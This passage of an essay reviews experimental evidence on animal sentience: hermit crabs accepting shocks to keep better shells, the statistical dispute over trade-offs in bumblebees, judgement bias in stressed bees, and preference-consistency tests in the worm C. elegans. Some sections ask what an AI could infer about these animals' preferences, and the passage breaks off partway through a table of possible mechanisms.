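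Even reliable results would leave room for doubt about whether the crabs feel anything. Mark Briffa, who also studies hermit crabs, objected to Elwood's 2022 review that simpler cognitive processes could explain everything in it, and that we should prefer those explanations for now. *Caution is required when considering sentience in animals* (Elwood, 2022) replies that the crabs' inspections and fights are prolonged and complex. But complex behaviour need not involve feeling. Brown and Birch think pain probably requires central processing of the injury signal, but the brain also combines information from many sources to control posture, and nobody feels that happening. The trade-offs do refute the view that crabs act only by reflex, but a sceptic can still say that their brains weigh things up without feeling them.

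### What an AI could take a hermit crab to want

An AI could conclude that a hermit crab prefers a periwinkle shell to a top shell, and either of them to no shell, until shocks make staying bad enough. This preference is specific, and its strength can be measured. In Appel and Elwood's first experiment, crabs in the better shell tolerated about 2.7 volts more before leaving (17.7 versus 14.99). *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes the crab as then treating its shell as one of low quality, so the AI should also expect the ranking to stay changed for a while after the shocks stop.

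These experiments give only a rough measure of how much shock a crab will accept to keep a better shell. Crabs in the rising-voltage experiment first reacted at about 9 volts, and those in the predator experiment at between 4 and 6, so voltages from the two can't be compared directly. A crab that held out to 17 volts had also received more shocks than one that left at 15, and nobody knows how much the number of shocks, rather than the voltage, affected when it left. Females also react at lower voltages than males. Comparing two species of shell gives only two points on a curve. An AI could get more points by offering shells at 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the ideal weight for each crab, as researchers have done in other studies, and measuring how much more shock crabs accept for each improvement.

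An AI could say less about the preferences of shore crabs than about those of hermit crabs. Shore crabs prefer a dark shelter to bright light and a safe shelter to one that shocks them. But in dim light they were less willing to enter a shelter even without shocks, and Barr and Elwood's results don't give a usable estimate of how much shock a crab would accept to avoid bright light.

None of this is strong evidence of foresight. Elwood describes land hermit crabs that gave up a shell they liked for a worse one that would fit through the only way out of a chamber, and he takes this to suggest some planning. But *Shelled shut-ins* (2026), a University of Plymouth study of *Pagurus bernhardus*, found that the crabs were more likely to escape when they didn't have to change shells first. Their behaviour showed awareness of their surroundings but no evidence of insight or planning. So when a crab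 stays in a shell that is shocking it because the water smells of a predator, the AI shouldn't assume that the crab has considered what would happen outside. It has responded to a smell, even though there was no need to hide in Magee and Elwood's tank.

Most of the crabs that left their shells went back to them, often after feeling around inside, so they probably wanted the same shell without the shocks. An AI that could switch off the current could give them that without knowing how much shock they would accept to keep a good shell. It would need to know how they make such trade-offs only if it could not satisfy both wants, such as when choosing between a poor shell with no disturbance and a good shell with some.

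## Bumblebees: a trade-off from memory and the dispute over its statistics

A bumblebee cannot tell how sweet a flower's nectar is until she lands and tastes it, so she chooses flowers by colour, position and memory. This makes bees a good test of whether an animal can make a trade-off from memory, which the hermit crab experiments left open because a crab in an electrified shell decides while it is receiving shocks. A bee that has learned which colour goes with heat and which with weak sugar can decide before she encounters either.

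In 2022 a group at Queen Mary University of London reported that bumblebees put up with heat to reach sweeter food, and that they relied on memory to do so. Jenny Read and Vivek Nityananda of Newcastle University re-analysed the data and found no support for the conclusion. The two groups disagree about the data from a few dozen bees and about how an animal that weighs things up differs from one with two separate reactions that pull in opposite directions.

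### Hot feeders with better sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 foragers from eight colonies, one at a time. Each bee could walk from her nest into an arena with four feeders, two marked pink and two marked yellow. The two feeders of one colour always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. Each bee first made several trips with every feeder at room temperature. After a 45-minute break she foraged again, with the two feeders that always held 40 per cent now heated to 55 °C.

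When all four feeders held 40 per cent sugar, the bees made half their feeding visits to the ones that the researchers later heated, and only 30 per cent once these were hot. So they avoided the heat when they could get equally strong sugar from a cool feeder. When the cool feeders held weaker sugar, the bees kept using the hot ones, and the weaker that sugar was, the more they used them.

The colours matter because a bee has to learn what each one comes with, and Gibbons and colleagues swapped them between bees so that a natural liking for one colour could not produce the result. The sugar solution had no scent, so a bee could judge its strength only by tasting it. On their first trip the bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding 2.45 times on average, and on their last trip 1.09 times, apparently because they had stopped checking each feeder and started choosing by colour or position.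 A bee that flies straight to pink, but would not have done so if yellow had been sweeter, must have stored something about what both colours offer, which requires processing in the brain. If sugar on the tongue merely dulled the heat sensors in her feet, that could not explain where she chose to land.

The measurement doesn't completely isolate memory, though. Gibbons and colleagues counted a visit as feeding only if the bee's tongue touched the feeder for more than three seconds. By then she could feel the heat and taste the sugar, so although she needed memory to choose where to land, she may not have needed it to decide whether to keep drinking.

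A follow-up experiment dealt with this by testing the bees without sugar or heat. The researchers trained bees on 40 per cent sugar feeders against either 10 or 40 per cent ones, heated the 40 per cent feeders in the second phase as before, and then offered the same colours in the same positions with only unheated water. The bees still favoured the colour of the hot feeder if it had offered much better sugar, and still avoided it if the sugar had been equal.

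This is the right experiment, but Brown and Birch put the sample at only ten bees. The researchers argue that the bees' choices in the water test did not differ significantly from their choices in training, but with so few animals a statistical test could easily miss a real difference.

### Two fixed reactions can look like a trade-off

Suppose a bee has two fixed tendencies. Sugar attracts her by an amount that depends only on its strength, and heat repels her by the same amount every time. She adds the two together and usually goes where the total is higher, with some randomness. Statisticians often write such a rule in log odds, a scale on which 0 means a fifty-fifty choice, 1 means choosing an option about 73 per cent of the time, 2 means 88 per cent and 3 means 95 per cent. With invented numbers, the rule might be:

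log odds of choosing the 40 per cent feeder = 0.1 × (40 − s) − h

Here s is the percentage of sugar in the other feeder, and h is the heat penalty, which is 1 if the 40 per cent feeder is hot and 0 if it isn't. The third column of the table shows what this bee would do. The last column shows what a different bee would do if its heat penalty grew from 0.2 when the other feeder has 10 per cent sugar to 1.4 when it has 40 per cent.

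| Sugar in the other feeder | Visits to the 40% feeder, no heat | Hot, fixed penalty | Hot, growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 88% | 94% |
| 20% | 88% | 73% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 27% | 20% |

Both bees seem to trade heat against sugar, even the one with the fixed penalty. Heat makes her choose a feeder 7 percentage points less often when the alternative is poor and 23 points less often when it is equally good, although she dislikes the heat exactly as much in both cases. The drop is smaller when the alternative is poor because a bee that already picks a feeder 95 times out of a hundred needs a large push to change her behaviour much.

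The second bee actually gives heat less weight when the alternative is poor. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. On the log-odds scale, the fixed penalty gives parallel lines for hot and cool feeders, while an interaction gives lines with different slopes. Gibbons and colleagues reported a steeper line for hot feeders.

*Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees* (Read and Nityananda, 2025), a critique later published in *Animal Behaviour*, works out what a trade-off would have to look like to support a claim about pain. It uses a signal detection model, which describes how a decision-maker turns noisy signals into choices. Read and Nityananda argue that two fixed, separate responses can produce a trade-off without interacting, and that a microbe could be wired to behave this way. A trade-off between heat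 and sugar is therefore not, on its own, new evidence that bees are sentient.

Other insects support their general point. Brown and Birch describe wasps that lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. The wasps come close to the best balance between staying and leaving, but some species seem to do it with a simple rule, such as leaving with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met. Natural selection shaped the rule according to the costs and benefits, so the wasp need not represent them.

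Even so, an interaction may not be quite the right test of weighing. A person who would pay £20 more for a quiet hotel room and £30 more for a sea view, whatever else the room offers, shows no interaction between noise and view, but she is still weighing them. For the same reason, the smooth surface that Balasko and Cabanac fitted to their rats' data would count as a sign of weighing whether or not cold and sweetness interacted.

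An interaction can also arise without anything we would call weighing. In 2024 Cazalé-Debat and colleagues reported that as a male fruit fly gets closer to mating, dopamine increasingly shuts down his response to visual threats. This is an interaction, since the threat affects him less when the reward is near, but it happens because one signal blocks another. A bee's memory of good sugar could similarly reduce her response to heat, and Gibbons and colleagues describe their result as evidence that bees modulate nociception. An interaction would therefore exclude the simplest rule but leave open whether the bee compares two things she values.

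### The exchange between the two groups

Read and Nityananda re-analysed the data from Gibbons and colleagues and found no reliable interaction of the kind originally reported. They objected that the original analysis had dropped nearly a third of the bees, that its statistical model was too complicated for the data, and that the result depended on a single bee, number 40.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2026, in *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*. They had excluded nine of the 41 bees, or 22 per cent, because they had not shown a significant preference for the sweeter feeders before any heating. They argue that a bee that hasn't learned which colour is sweeter can't reveal a trade-off, even if she is capable of one. The two sides' figures may both be fair. None of the ten bees offered equal sugar failed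 the test, so the nine must have come from the other 31, which is 29 per cent of that group. That leaves 22 bees spread over three concentrations of sugar. But the exclusions do not seem to have created the result, since Gibbons and colleagues still find the interaction when they include all 41 bees.

Gibbons and colleagues also corrected an error in their 2022 paper. It had given the interaction a P value of 0.039, which came from an earlier version of their model, and the right figure was 0.033. A P value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no interaction. Both figures are below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance, so the correction makes little difference in itself. It matters to the dispute because, according to Gibbons and colleagues, their critics had been attacking the earlier version of the model.

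Most of the disagreement concerns random slopes, which here allow the effect of heat to vary from bee to bee. Each bee made many visits, and visits by the same bee resemble each other more than visits by different bees, so a model has to allow for differences between individuals. In Read and Nityananda's simpler model, bees can differ in how much they favour the 40 per cent feeders to begin with, but heat changes every bee's choices by the same amount. The model in the reply also includes random slopes.

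Gibbons and colleagues seem to have the stronger case. Their model fits the data much better on a standard score that penalises complexity (230 against 314, where lower is better). An analysis that ignores real differences between individuals also tends to be too confident, because it treats many visits by one unusual bee as independent evidence. As one would expect if that were happening, the simpler model gives an interaction in the opposite direction that disappears without bee 40. In Gibbons and colleagues' model, the original interaction remains without her (P = 0.041).

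Read and Nityananda had dropped the random slopes because the software warned that the model was "singular", meaning roughly that there were too few data to estimate everything in it. Gibbons and colleagues answer that such a warning doesn't justify dropping a component that the data clearly support. They add that two variants of their model, which handle the problematic part differently, lead to the same conclusion.

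But the same figures show that the data can settle little. The bees' responses to heat varied with an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 on the log-odds scale, while the average drop from 50 to 30 per cent in the bees offered equal sugar is only about 0.85 on that scale. Some bees must have reacted to the heat very differently from others, and with so few bees in each group, a handful of unusual ones could change the slopes. In the reply, the P values for the main analysis and its variations on the sample range from 0.033 to 0.041, all slightly below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

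In *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*, Read and Nityananda (2026) consider revised models and maintain their conclusion. They use no new data, so the two groups are fitting different models to the same visits.

The two sides agree on several points. Gibbons and colleagues quote Read and Nityananda as accepting that the bees "must have been generating their reward signal via an internal representation", since the bees could not sense the sugar before choosing. Read and Nityananda also accept that an interaction in this experiment would rule out their simple rule, and that one could then view the bees as making the kind of flexible trade-off that others take as evidence of sentience. Gibbons and colleagues accept that a trade-off with fixed values would not be enough, and that no trade-off can confirm sentience by itself. The remaining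 dispute is about whether the interaction exists.

The dispute doesn't divide people who care about bees from people who don't. Nityananda, who has begun to study insect welfare, suggests in Wild Animal Initiative's *A novel field method for assessing bumblebee welfare* (2026) that if any insect could prompt the recognition people feel towards mammals, it might be the bumblebee.

### An experiment that could settle it

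More bees would help, but the design also needs changing, because the heated phase always came second in the 2022 experiment. By then each bee had made more trips and may have become better at telling good feeders from poor ones. Better discrimination would make her choices depend more steeply on sugar, and Gibbons and colleagues interpret a steeper line in the heated phase as an interaction. Adding random slopes to the statistical model would not remove this problem.

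Random visits could also distort the comparison. Suppose the first bee in the table picks a feeder at random on one visit in ten. Her penalty for heat is still fixed at 1, but an analyst who didn't know about the random visits would estimate it at about 0.6 when the alternative is 10 per cent sugar and 0.9 when it is 40 per cent. The difference would again look like an interaction in the reported direction. Neither possibility shows that the 2022 result is wrong, but a P value cannot rule out either one.

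A better experiment would expose some bees to heat first and have others forage through both phases without heat, to measure the effect of practice alone. It would use several temperatures as well as several strengths of sugar, since a single temperature can't show how much extra sugar makes up for each extra degree. The two research groups would agree on the exclusion rule and the statistical model before testing any bees. At the end, many more than ten bees would each choose among the same colours with neither sugar nor heat present. If the lines for heated and unheated feeders still differed in slope, and differed in the final test too, the simple rule would fail. If the lines were parallel, bees might still be adding up remembered values, but the results would not support Gibbons and colleagues' claim that bees flexibly change the weight they give to heat.

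### Insects that eat while something eats them

Regardless of the statistics, many biologists have doubted that insects feel pain because insects can seem indifferent to severe injuries. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues collected cases of this, including a locust that went on feeding while a mantis ate it and insects that kept putting their full weight on crushed feet. A mammal with such injuries would limp, stop eating or try to get away.

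These cases should lower our confidence that insects feel injuries as we do. But the locust's behavior has at least two possible explanations that don't require it to feel nothing. It may have no nociceptors that respond to that kind of damage, just as some sharks and rays may not feel cuts. Or feeding may suppress its response to injury, just as hunger suppresses lasting pain in mice. Under either explanation, we still wouldn't know whether the locust can feel bad in other ways, such as when it gets too hot.

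*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the claim that insects ignore their wounds rested on anecdotes, with no measurements or control groups. The researchers touched one antenna of each bee with a 65 °C probe in one group and an unheated probe in another, and left a third group alone. In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed that antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed the touched antenna for 1.19 seconds and the other for 0.55 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

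The response was brief. Over the full 25 minutes, the bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other, but the heat made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that the effect of such a short touch wore off after two minutes, and that a worse injury would matter for longer. Injured trout did not eat for hours.

A sceptic can also explain brief grooming, because rats without a working forebrain still lick and bite an injured spot. Gibbons and colleagues reply that their bees must have been using their brains, since signals from the antenna enter the brain directly. But any reflex that starts in the antenna passes through the brain, just as one that starts in a rat's hind leg passes through the spinal cord, so the anatomy doesn't show that the bees were doing more than reacting.

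*Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* (2026) reports a longer-lasting change in black garden ants, which develop allodynia, a response to normally harmless things, and hyperalgesia, a stronger response to harmful ones. Scientists had previously studied such states in only one insect, the fruit fly. Together with the grooming, this is good evidence against the idea that insects take no notice of damage. But a spinal cord cut off from the brain also becomes more sensitive to touch after uncontrollable shocks, so increased sensitivity is weak evidence of feeling.

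Queen Mary University of London's *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* reports a review by the same group, which scored insects on the eight criteria that Birch's team had used for crabs and octopuses. Flies and cockroaches met six, enough for "strong evidence" of pain. Bees, wasps and ants met four, and moths, butterflies, crickets and grasshoppers met three. The grooming experiment gave bees a fifth and moved them up to "strong evidence". But one of their original four was the motivational trade-off, which depends on a disputed slope in one experiment. If Read and Nityananda are right that the trade-off doesn't hold up, bees go back to four and lose the "strong evidence" rating.

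That is a reason not to put much weight on the labels. A criterion supported by dozens of experiments counts the same as one supported by a single small study, and an insect can miss a criterion merely because nobody has tested it. Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates, partly because of the central complex, a brain region that combines information from the senses. Bees' place on his list therefore doesn't depend on the heated-feeder results.

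### Pessimistic and optimistic bees

Psychologists have found that anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous situations negatively. Animal welfare researchers adapted this finding into a test that needs no words. They teach an animal that one signal predicts a good outcome and another predicts a worse one, then present a signal halfway between the two. If a bad experience makes the animal treat the halfway signal as if it predicted the worse outcome, researchers call the change a pessimistic judgement bias.

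Read and Nityananda ran such a test with Olga Procenko and found the bias. In *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement bias test* (Procenko and colleagues, 2024), bumblebees learned that one colour meant a high reward in one chamber and another meant a low reward in a different chamber. Next, the researchers shook some bees, trapped others and left the rest undisturbed. They then showed all the bees the two learned colours and three intermediate ones.

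The analysis uses the kind of model that the critics had applied to the heated feeders. The colours run from C = 1 (high reward) to C = 5 (low reward), and the probability that a bee makes the optimistic choice is:

P(optimistic) = F((B − C) ÷ σ)

F is the S-shaped curve that turns log odds into a probability, σ is the amount of noise in the bee's perception, and B is her boundary, the colour at which she is equally likely to make either choice. Undisturbed bees had a boundary of 3.38, slightly to the low-reward side of the middle colour. Shaking moved it to 2.55, and trapping to about 2.7. With σ at 0.56, the model implies that an undisturbed bee treats the middle colour as a sign of high reward about 66 per cent of the time, and a shaken bee about 31 per cent.

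Shaking moved the curve sideways without changing its slope, so there was no interaction. The stressed bees told the colours apart as well as the others did, but needed a colour closer to the good one before they would act on it. If shaking had merely confused the bees or blurred their sight, σ would have risen and the curve would have flattened.

Stress could have moved the boundary by making high rewards seem less likely or less attractive, since a bee gains from the optimistic choice only if a high reward is likely and she values it. Procenko and colleagues found that a lower expectation of high rewards accounted for the change.

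Good experiences can have the opposite effect. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka and colleagues, 2025) describes bees that responded more readily to ambiguous signals after an unexpected taste of sugar, an effect that depended on dopamine. Bees were more hesitant after a simulated predator attack. Fruit flies behave similarly. In 2018, Deakin and colleagues taught flies to associate one smell with sugar and another with electric shock, shook some of them, and then offered the flies a mixture of the two smells. The shaken flies were less likely to approach it.

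Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa object in *Do Insects Have Emotions?* (2017) that an unexpected sugar reward increases a bee's appetite, so she accepts options she would otherwise refuse, and that there is no need to speak of emotion. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is also a mental state, so this only replaces one mental-state explanation with another. Their reply seems inadequate because motivation can be a mental state without being felt, so calling it one doesn't show that the bees felt anything.

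Experiments are a better answer. *Shared feelings?* (2026) describes work by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, who trained bees in a T-shaped maze. For example, the right arm held 50 per cent sugar and the left arm only water when the maze was blue, while the left arm held 30 per cent sugar and the right arm only water when it was green. An optimistic bee in a maze of an in-between colour should turn right. Bees that had just received sugar did so more often than the controls, with 48 bees in each group. A more active bee would reach the end of the maze sooner but have no more reason to turn right than left. However, the sugar may have made the bees value the 50 per cent solution more, without making them expect it more.

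Judgement bias shows that a bee's recent experience changes her later decisions about unrelated things, in a way that resembles the effect of mood in people. It is better evidence of something like emotion than grooming is, and it doesn't depend on the disputed trade-off. But it has the same limit as the work on rats, because expecting less from the world after meeting danger would be useful to an animal whether or not it felt anything.

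### What an AI could take a bumblebee to want

An AI could conclude with some confidence that a foraging bumblebee prefers stronger sugar to weaker, and a cool feeder to one at 55 °C when both offer the same food. The dispute over the interaction doesn't affect either conclusion. Bees act on both preferences using learned colours, so they are ranking remembered outcomes as well as reacting to what they taste or feel at the moment.

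The AI could not say how much heat a bee would accept for a given improvement in sugar. The 2022 experiment used one temperature, and the researchers and their critics disagree about whether heat has a constant weight in the bees' choices. Balasko and Cabanac's experiments support a rough estimate of this kind of trade-off for thirsty rats, but nobody has one for bees. If the AI managed a greenhouse with some hot flowers, it would be sensible to cool them rather than add sugar to compensate, because the AI knows that bees prefer less heat and more sugar but not how much sugar would make up for the heat.

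An AI would also have to avoid mistaking the signal for the thing wanted. Bees in the water test flew to the colour that had once offered good sugar, and an AI that watched only their landings might have concluded that they liked pink. A bee's mood also matters. A bee that someone has just shaken may refuse a flower she would otherwise have tried, and the AI should treat her refusal as an effect of the shaking, not as a lasting dislike of the flower.

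A forager may also accept a hot feeder for better sugar because of an evolved tendency to feed the colony, more than to satisfy her own hunger. She carries most of what she collects back to the nest, where it feeds other workers and the young, and the bees in the experiment went home between trips to the feeders. Someone who burns their hand taking food to their children can tell us that they wanted to do it, but a bee can't. The choices show that the forager will bear the heat, but not whether she would choose to if the colony didn't need food.

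## A worm with 302 neurons that chooses consistently

Researchers can't easily tell whether heat has a fixed weight in a bee's choices, partly because nobody can yet trace those choices through a bee's brain. They can often identify the cells responsible for a trade-off in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long that lives in rotting fruit and eats bacteria. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have named all of them and mapped how they connect.

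The worm passes two tests that seem to reveal preferences. It crosses a dangerous barrier more readily when it smells more food on the other side or when it is hungry, and its choices between two foods meet a standard of consistency that economists devised for human consumers. Many people assume that so small an animal feels nothing. If they are right, passing these tests is weaker evidence of feeling in rats, crabs and bees than it seemed.

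### Hungry worms and a ring of sugar

In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans* (2016), Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues drew a ring of concentrated fructose, one centimetre across, on a plate of agar jelly. At that concentration, the sugar draws water out of a worm's body and can kill it. Outside the ring they put two tiny drops of diacetyl, a chemical whose odour usually comes from food. They placed ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left after fifteen minutes.

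About 30 per cent of the worms crossed the ring when there was no odour, and 80 per cent when there was. Weaker odours had smaller effects, and the odour did not make worms that lacked the receptor for diacetyl any more likely to cross. When the researchers made the ring 50 per cent stronger, hardly any well-fed worms crossed, even with the odour. Fifteen minutes without food made no difference, but about half the worms crossed after an hour, and more did after five hours.

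The worm detects the odour with a pair of neurons called AWA and the fructose with a pair called ASH. Both pairs send signals through intermediate neurons to a third pair, RIM. The odour inhibits RIM and the fructose excites it, and an excited RIM makes the worm more likely to back up and turn. Signals compete in a similar way in AVA, a pair of neurons that drives backward movement. *GABAergic motor neurons bias locomotor decision-making in C. elegans* (2020) reports that a two-second puff of concentrated glycerol near the nose excited AVA for a long time, but much less when the worm was bathed in diacetyl.

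Hunger acts through a feedback loop. When fructose excites RIM, RIM releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive to fructose. ASH then excites RIM further. Hunger inhibits RIM, which weakens the loop, so a hungry worm is less sensitive to the barrier.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the loop. About half of the worms that lacked the tyramine receptor crossed the stronger ring even when well fed, and an hour without food didn't raise that number. About half of well-fed worms also crossed when RIM was silenced. Adding tyramine to the plate kept hungry worms inside as though they had just eaten. Five hours without food made even the worms without the receptor more likely to cross, through a pathway that the researchers didn't identify, so the loop doesn't explain everything. Harmful bacteria in a worm's gut can override the effect of hunger,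 according to *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026).

None of this looks much like weighing the need for food against the danger of drying out. After an hour without food, the worm's warning signal about the barrier is simply weaker. But hunger also weakens a mouse's response to a lasting injury, and most scientists think that mice feel pain. So the fact that hunger suppresses a warning signal doesn't show that an animal lacks feelings.

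### When choices contradict each other

The worm crosses a barrier more often when hungry, which shows that its behaviour responds to two things at once but not that it has a stable ranking. Economists test for a stable ranking by checking many choices for contradictions, using a rule called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

Suppose a shopper buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost no more. She has directly revealed that she likes X at least as much as Y. If she also reveals that she likes Y at least as much as Z, she has indirectly revealed that she likes X at least as much as Z. GARP rules out one thing:

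If a shopper has revealed, directly or indirectly, that she likes X at least as much as Y, she never buys Y when X would have cost less.

Suppose a shopper has 8 dollars to spend on fruit each day. On Monday oranges cost 2 dollars and apples 1 dollar, and she buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and she buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

| | Cost of 3 oranges and 2 apples | Cost of 2 oranges and 3 apples |
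|---|---|---|
| Monday (oranges $2, apples $1) | $8, bought | $7 |
| Tuesday (oranges $1, apples $2) | $7 | $8, bought |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's bundle of 2 oranges and 3 apples and had a dollar left for another apple. Assuming she prefers more fruit to less, she would rank that larger bundle above Tuesday's. She chose 3 oranges and 2 apples instead, so she must rank Monday's bundle above Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's bundle and had a dollar left for another orange, so by the same reasoning she must rank Tuesday's bundle above Monday's. No single ranking can produce both choices.

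If she had bought 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday and 4 oranges and 2 apples on Tuesday, her choices would have been consistent. Each bundle would have cost 10 dollars on the day she didn't buy it, so she never turned down a bundle she could afford.

Economists have proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced them. A utility function gives each bundle a score, and the shopper behaves as if she always picks the highest-scoring bundle she can afford. The proof doesn't establish whether she calculates scores or has any in her head.

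### Bacteria at a price

Katzen, Chung and colleagues, in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), found a way to assign prices to a worm's food. *C. elegans* swallows bacteria by pumping its throat, and each pump takes effort. If the bacteria are half as dense, the worm needs twice as many pumps to eat the same amount. The researchers therefore treated pumps as money and defined the price of a food as 1 divided by its density.

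The researchers clamped each worm by the middle in a small chip, leaving its head free to swing between two streams. One stream held *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other held *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow somewhat more slowly. Electrodes recorded every pump for twelve minutes. Each pump drew from only one stream, so the worm could eat more of one food only by eating less of the other. The researchers offered seven combinations of densities to 203 worms, about half of which had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods.

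The worms made a larger share of their pumps on the better food as it became denser, and most of their pumps on the poorer food when the better one was dilute enough. Worms that had already lived with both foods favoured the better one more strongly. This learning seems to depend on dopamine, because a day with both foods had no detectable effect on the preferences of mutants with very little dopamine. Other researchers have reversed worms' food preferences by pairing the less preferred food with cocaine or methamphetamine.

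When Katzen and colleagues averaged the worms' choices for each combination, they found no violations of GARP. A utility function that economists often use to model human consumers also fitted the averages well.

### What passing the test is worth

This result is weaker than it sounds, as Katzen and colleagues partly acknowledge. They calculated that a worm dividing its pumps at random would pass on their seven combinations 87 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent of the time on a set of eleven combinations that researchers use with people. They didn't test worms on the harder set, but predicted their choices from the first experiment and estimated at least a 98 per cent chance of no violations.

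They also proved why worms would be so likely to pass. If a worm uses a share f of its pumps on the better food, and that food has density D, the worm eats f × D of it. The proof compares two offers, A and B, where the better food is denser relative to the other food in B than in A.

1. If one offer is at least as generous with both foods, the worm can't contradict itself, because the stingier offer never includes the bundle it chose from the more generous one with pumps to spare.
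2. Otherwise, B must have denser better food and thinner poorer food than A. To contradict itself, the worm would have to eat less of the better food under B than under A.
3. But f is at least as high under B if the worm never cuts the better food's share when that food becomes relatively cheaper. D is higher under B too, so f × D must be higher.

Any chooser that follows this simple tendency will satisfy GARP. A machine that alternated steadily between the streams, spending half its pumps in each whatever they contained, would satisfy it perfectly. The worms also adjusted their choices to density and past experience. These adjustments make their behaviour interesting, but a perfect GARP score doesn't require them.

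Each worm faced only one of the seven combinations, so no individual worm could contradict itself. The consistent choices are averages over groups of six to twenty-eight worms. If some worms strongly favoured one food and others the opposite, the averages could be consistent but reveal little about any single worm.

One reviewer, whose comments *eLife* published with Katzen and colleagues' paper, suspected that the worms weren't choosing between two goods. If the better food gave off more of one attractive odour, worms could steer towards the stronger smell and produce the same results. Katzen and colleagues then measured the chemicals that each food gives off and found that the poorer food released more of the known attractants. They also pointed out that worms eat either food more slowly when it is unfamiliar, so they must be able to tell the two apart by more than intensity. The reviewer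 was enthusiastic about publication but still thought the simpler explanation possible.

Another reviewer objected that people in GARP experiments make a single decision, whereas a worm makes many small ones, and bending its body to switch streams may take effort each time. The researchers answered that economists also look at what is in a shopper's trolley at the end of a trip, not how she filled it. This seems a good defence of the method, but the reviewer's broader complaint, that the same equations can describe two things without the same process causing both, also seems right. During review, the researchers removed "exactly" from the paper's original title, which described worms as choosing "exactly as if" maximising utility.

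The worms usually ate a mixture of the two foods, and nobody knows what they were maximising, if anything. Worms that maximised their intake of the better food would have stayed in that stream as much as they could, and worms that maximised total food would have stayed in the denser one. Worms that maximised growth should also have chosen the denser stream, because the two foods support such similar growth rates. The worms might benefit from variety or from checking the other stream for something better, or they might just be unable to stop swinging their heads in time. The researchers also looked for a neural signal of utility in AWC, a pair of neurons that responds to changes in food, but its activity matched neither the utility of the worm's choice nor any of the other economic quantities they tried.

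Worms are less consistent when choosing between smells. In a 2019 addendum to their paper on irrational behaviour in *C. elegans*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues cited a second group that had also found it. The worms' preferences usually, but not always, form a consistent order, and adding a third smell sometimes changes which of the first two they choose. Worms have only two pairs of neurons for detecting attractive airborne odours, so one smell can interfere with their detection of another. People also make inconsistent choices.

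### Does the worm discredit the test?

In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki, Brown and Key (2023) conclude that *C. elegans* meets five of the eight criteria that Birch's team used to assess crabs: it detects harmful stimuli, integrates information from different senses, responds to drugs that change its reaction to harm, makes motivational trade-offs and learns by association. Bees also meet five, if we count the disputed trade-off.

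According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *The conscious nematode*, Elizabeth Irvine assumed in 2020 that *C. elegans* is not conscious, and inferred that several of the markers of consciousness it meets, including trade-offs, are no good as evidence. Someone who trusted the markers more than the assumption could infer instead that the worm is probably sentient.

Zalucki and colleagues, including Brian Key, who argues that fish feel no pain, suppose for the sake of argument that worms are sentient and that feeling drives their trade-offs. They find that two sensory neurons and three intermediate ones are enough for a hungry worm to decide whether to avoid an unpleasant odour. Similar circuits exist in the human spinal cord, retina and primary visual cortex, none of which they think can produce experience alone. They conclude that making a trade-off is not a criterion for feeling.

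The argument shows that some trade-offs need only a very simple mechanism, but it can't show that worms feel nothing. The five neurons explain one behaviour, and the worm has nearly three hundred others that might contribute to feeling. The argument also doesn't show that an animal with a more complex way of making trade-offs feels nothing when it makes them.

Björn Brembs, a neurogeneticist at the University of Regensburg, takes the objection further. He argues that once we know the worm's circuit, its apparent weighing of hunger against danger reduces to "a single inhibitory synapse", and that the same could happen to every behavioural criterion as neurobiology advances. But human choices also depend on circuits, and a complete account of the neurons that make someone snatch her child out of a fire wouldn't show that she felt no fear. Finding a mechanism is evidence against feeling in an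 animal only if we have some reason to think that this kind of mechanism works without feeling.

Trade-offs don't even require neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that bright light damages. Discover Magazine describes an experiment in which Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it a choice between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal under bright light. *Slime moulds use heuristics* (2015) reports that the organism balances risk against food quality, and Katzen and colleagues note that its choices between pairs of foods form a consistent order. If slime moulds feel nothing, as almost everyone believes, then neither a trade-off nor a consistent ranking is enough to show feeling.

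### Seven ways to make the same trade-off

Brown and Birch think it would be wrong to discard trade-offs as a marker just because nematodes make them, since we can't rule out that nematodes are sentient. After an electric shock, worms speed up and ignore food for a while, which one group described as "a form of emotion, akin to fear". Brown and Birch accept that the simplicity of the worm's circuits supports the sceptics, but they reply that the evidence a trade-off provides depends on how the animal makes it. They list seven possible mechanisms, which the table applies to a thirsty rat that crosses a cold tunnel for a sweet drink.

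| Mechanism | Why the rat crosses | Is feeling involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | It considers how the cold and the drink feel, along with whatever else it knows, and decides | Yes |
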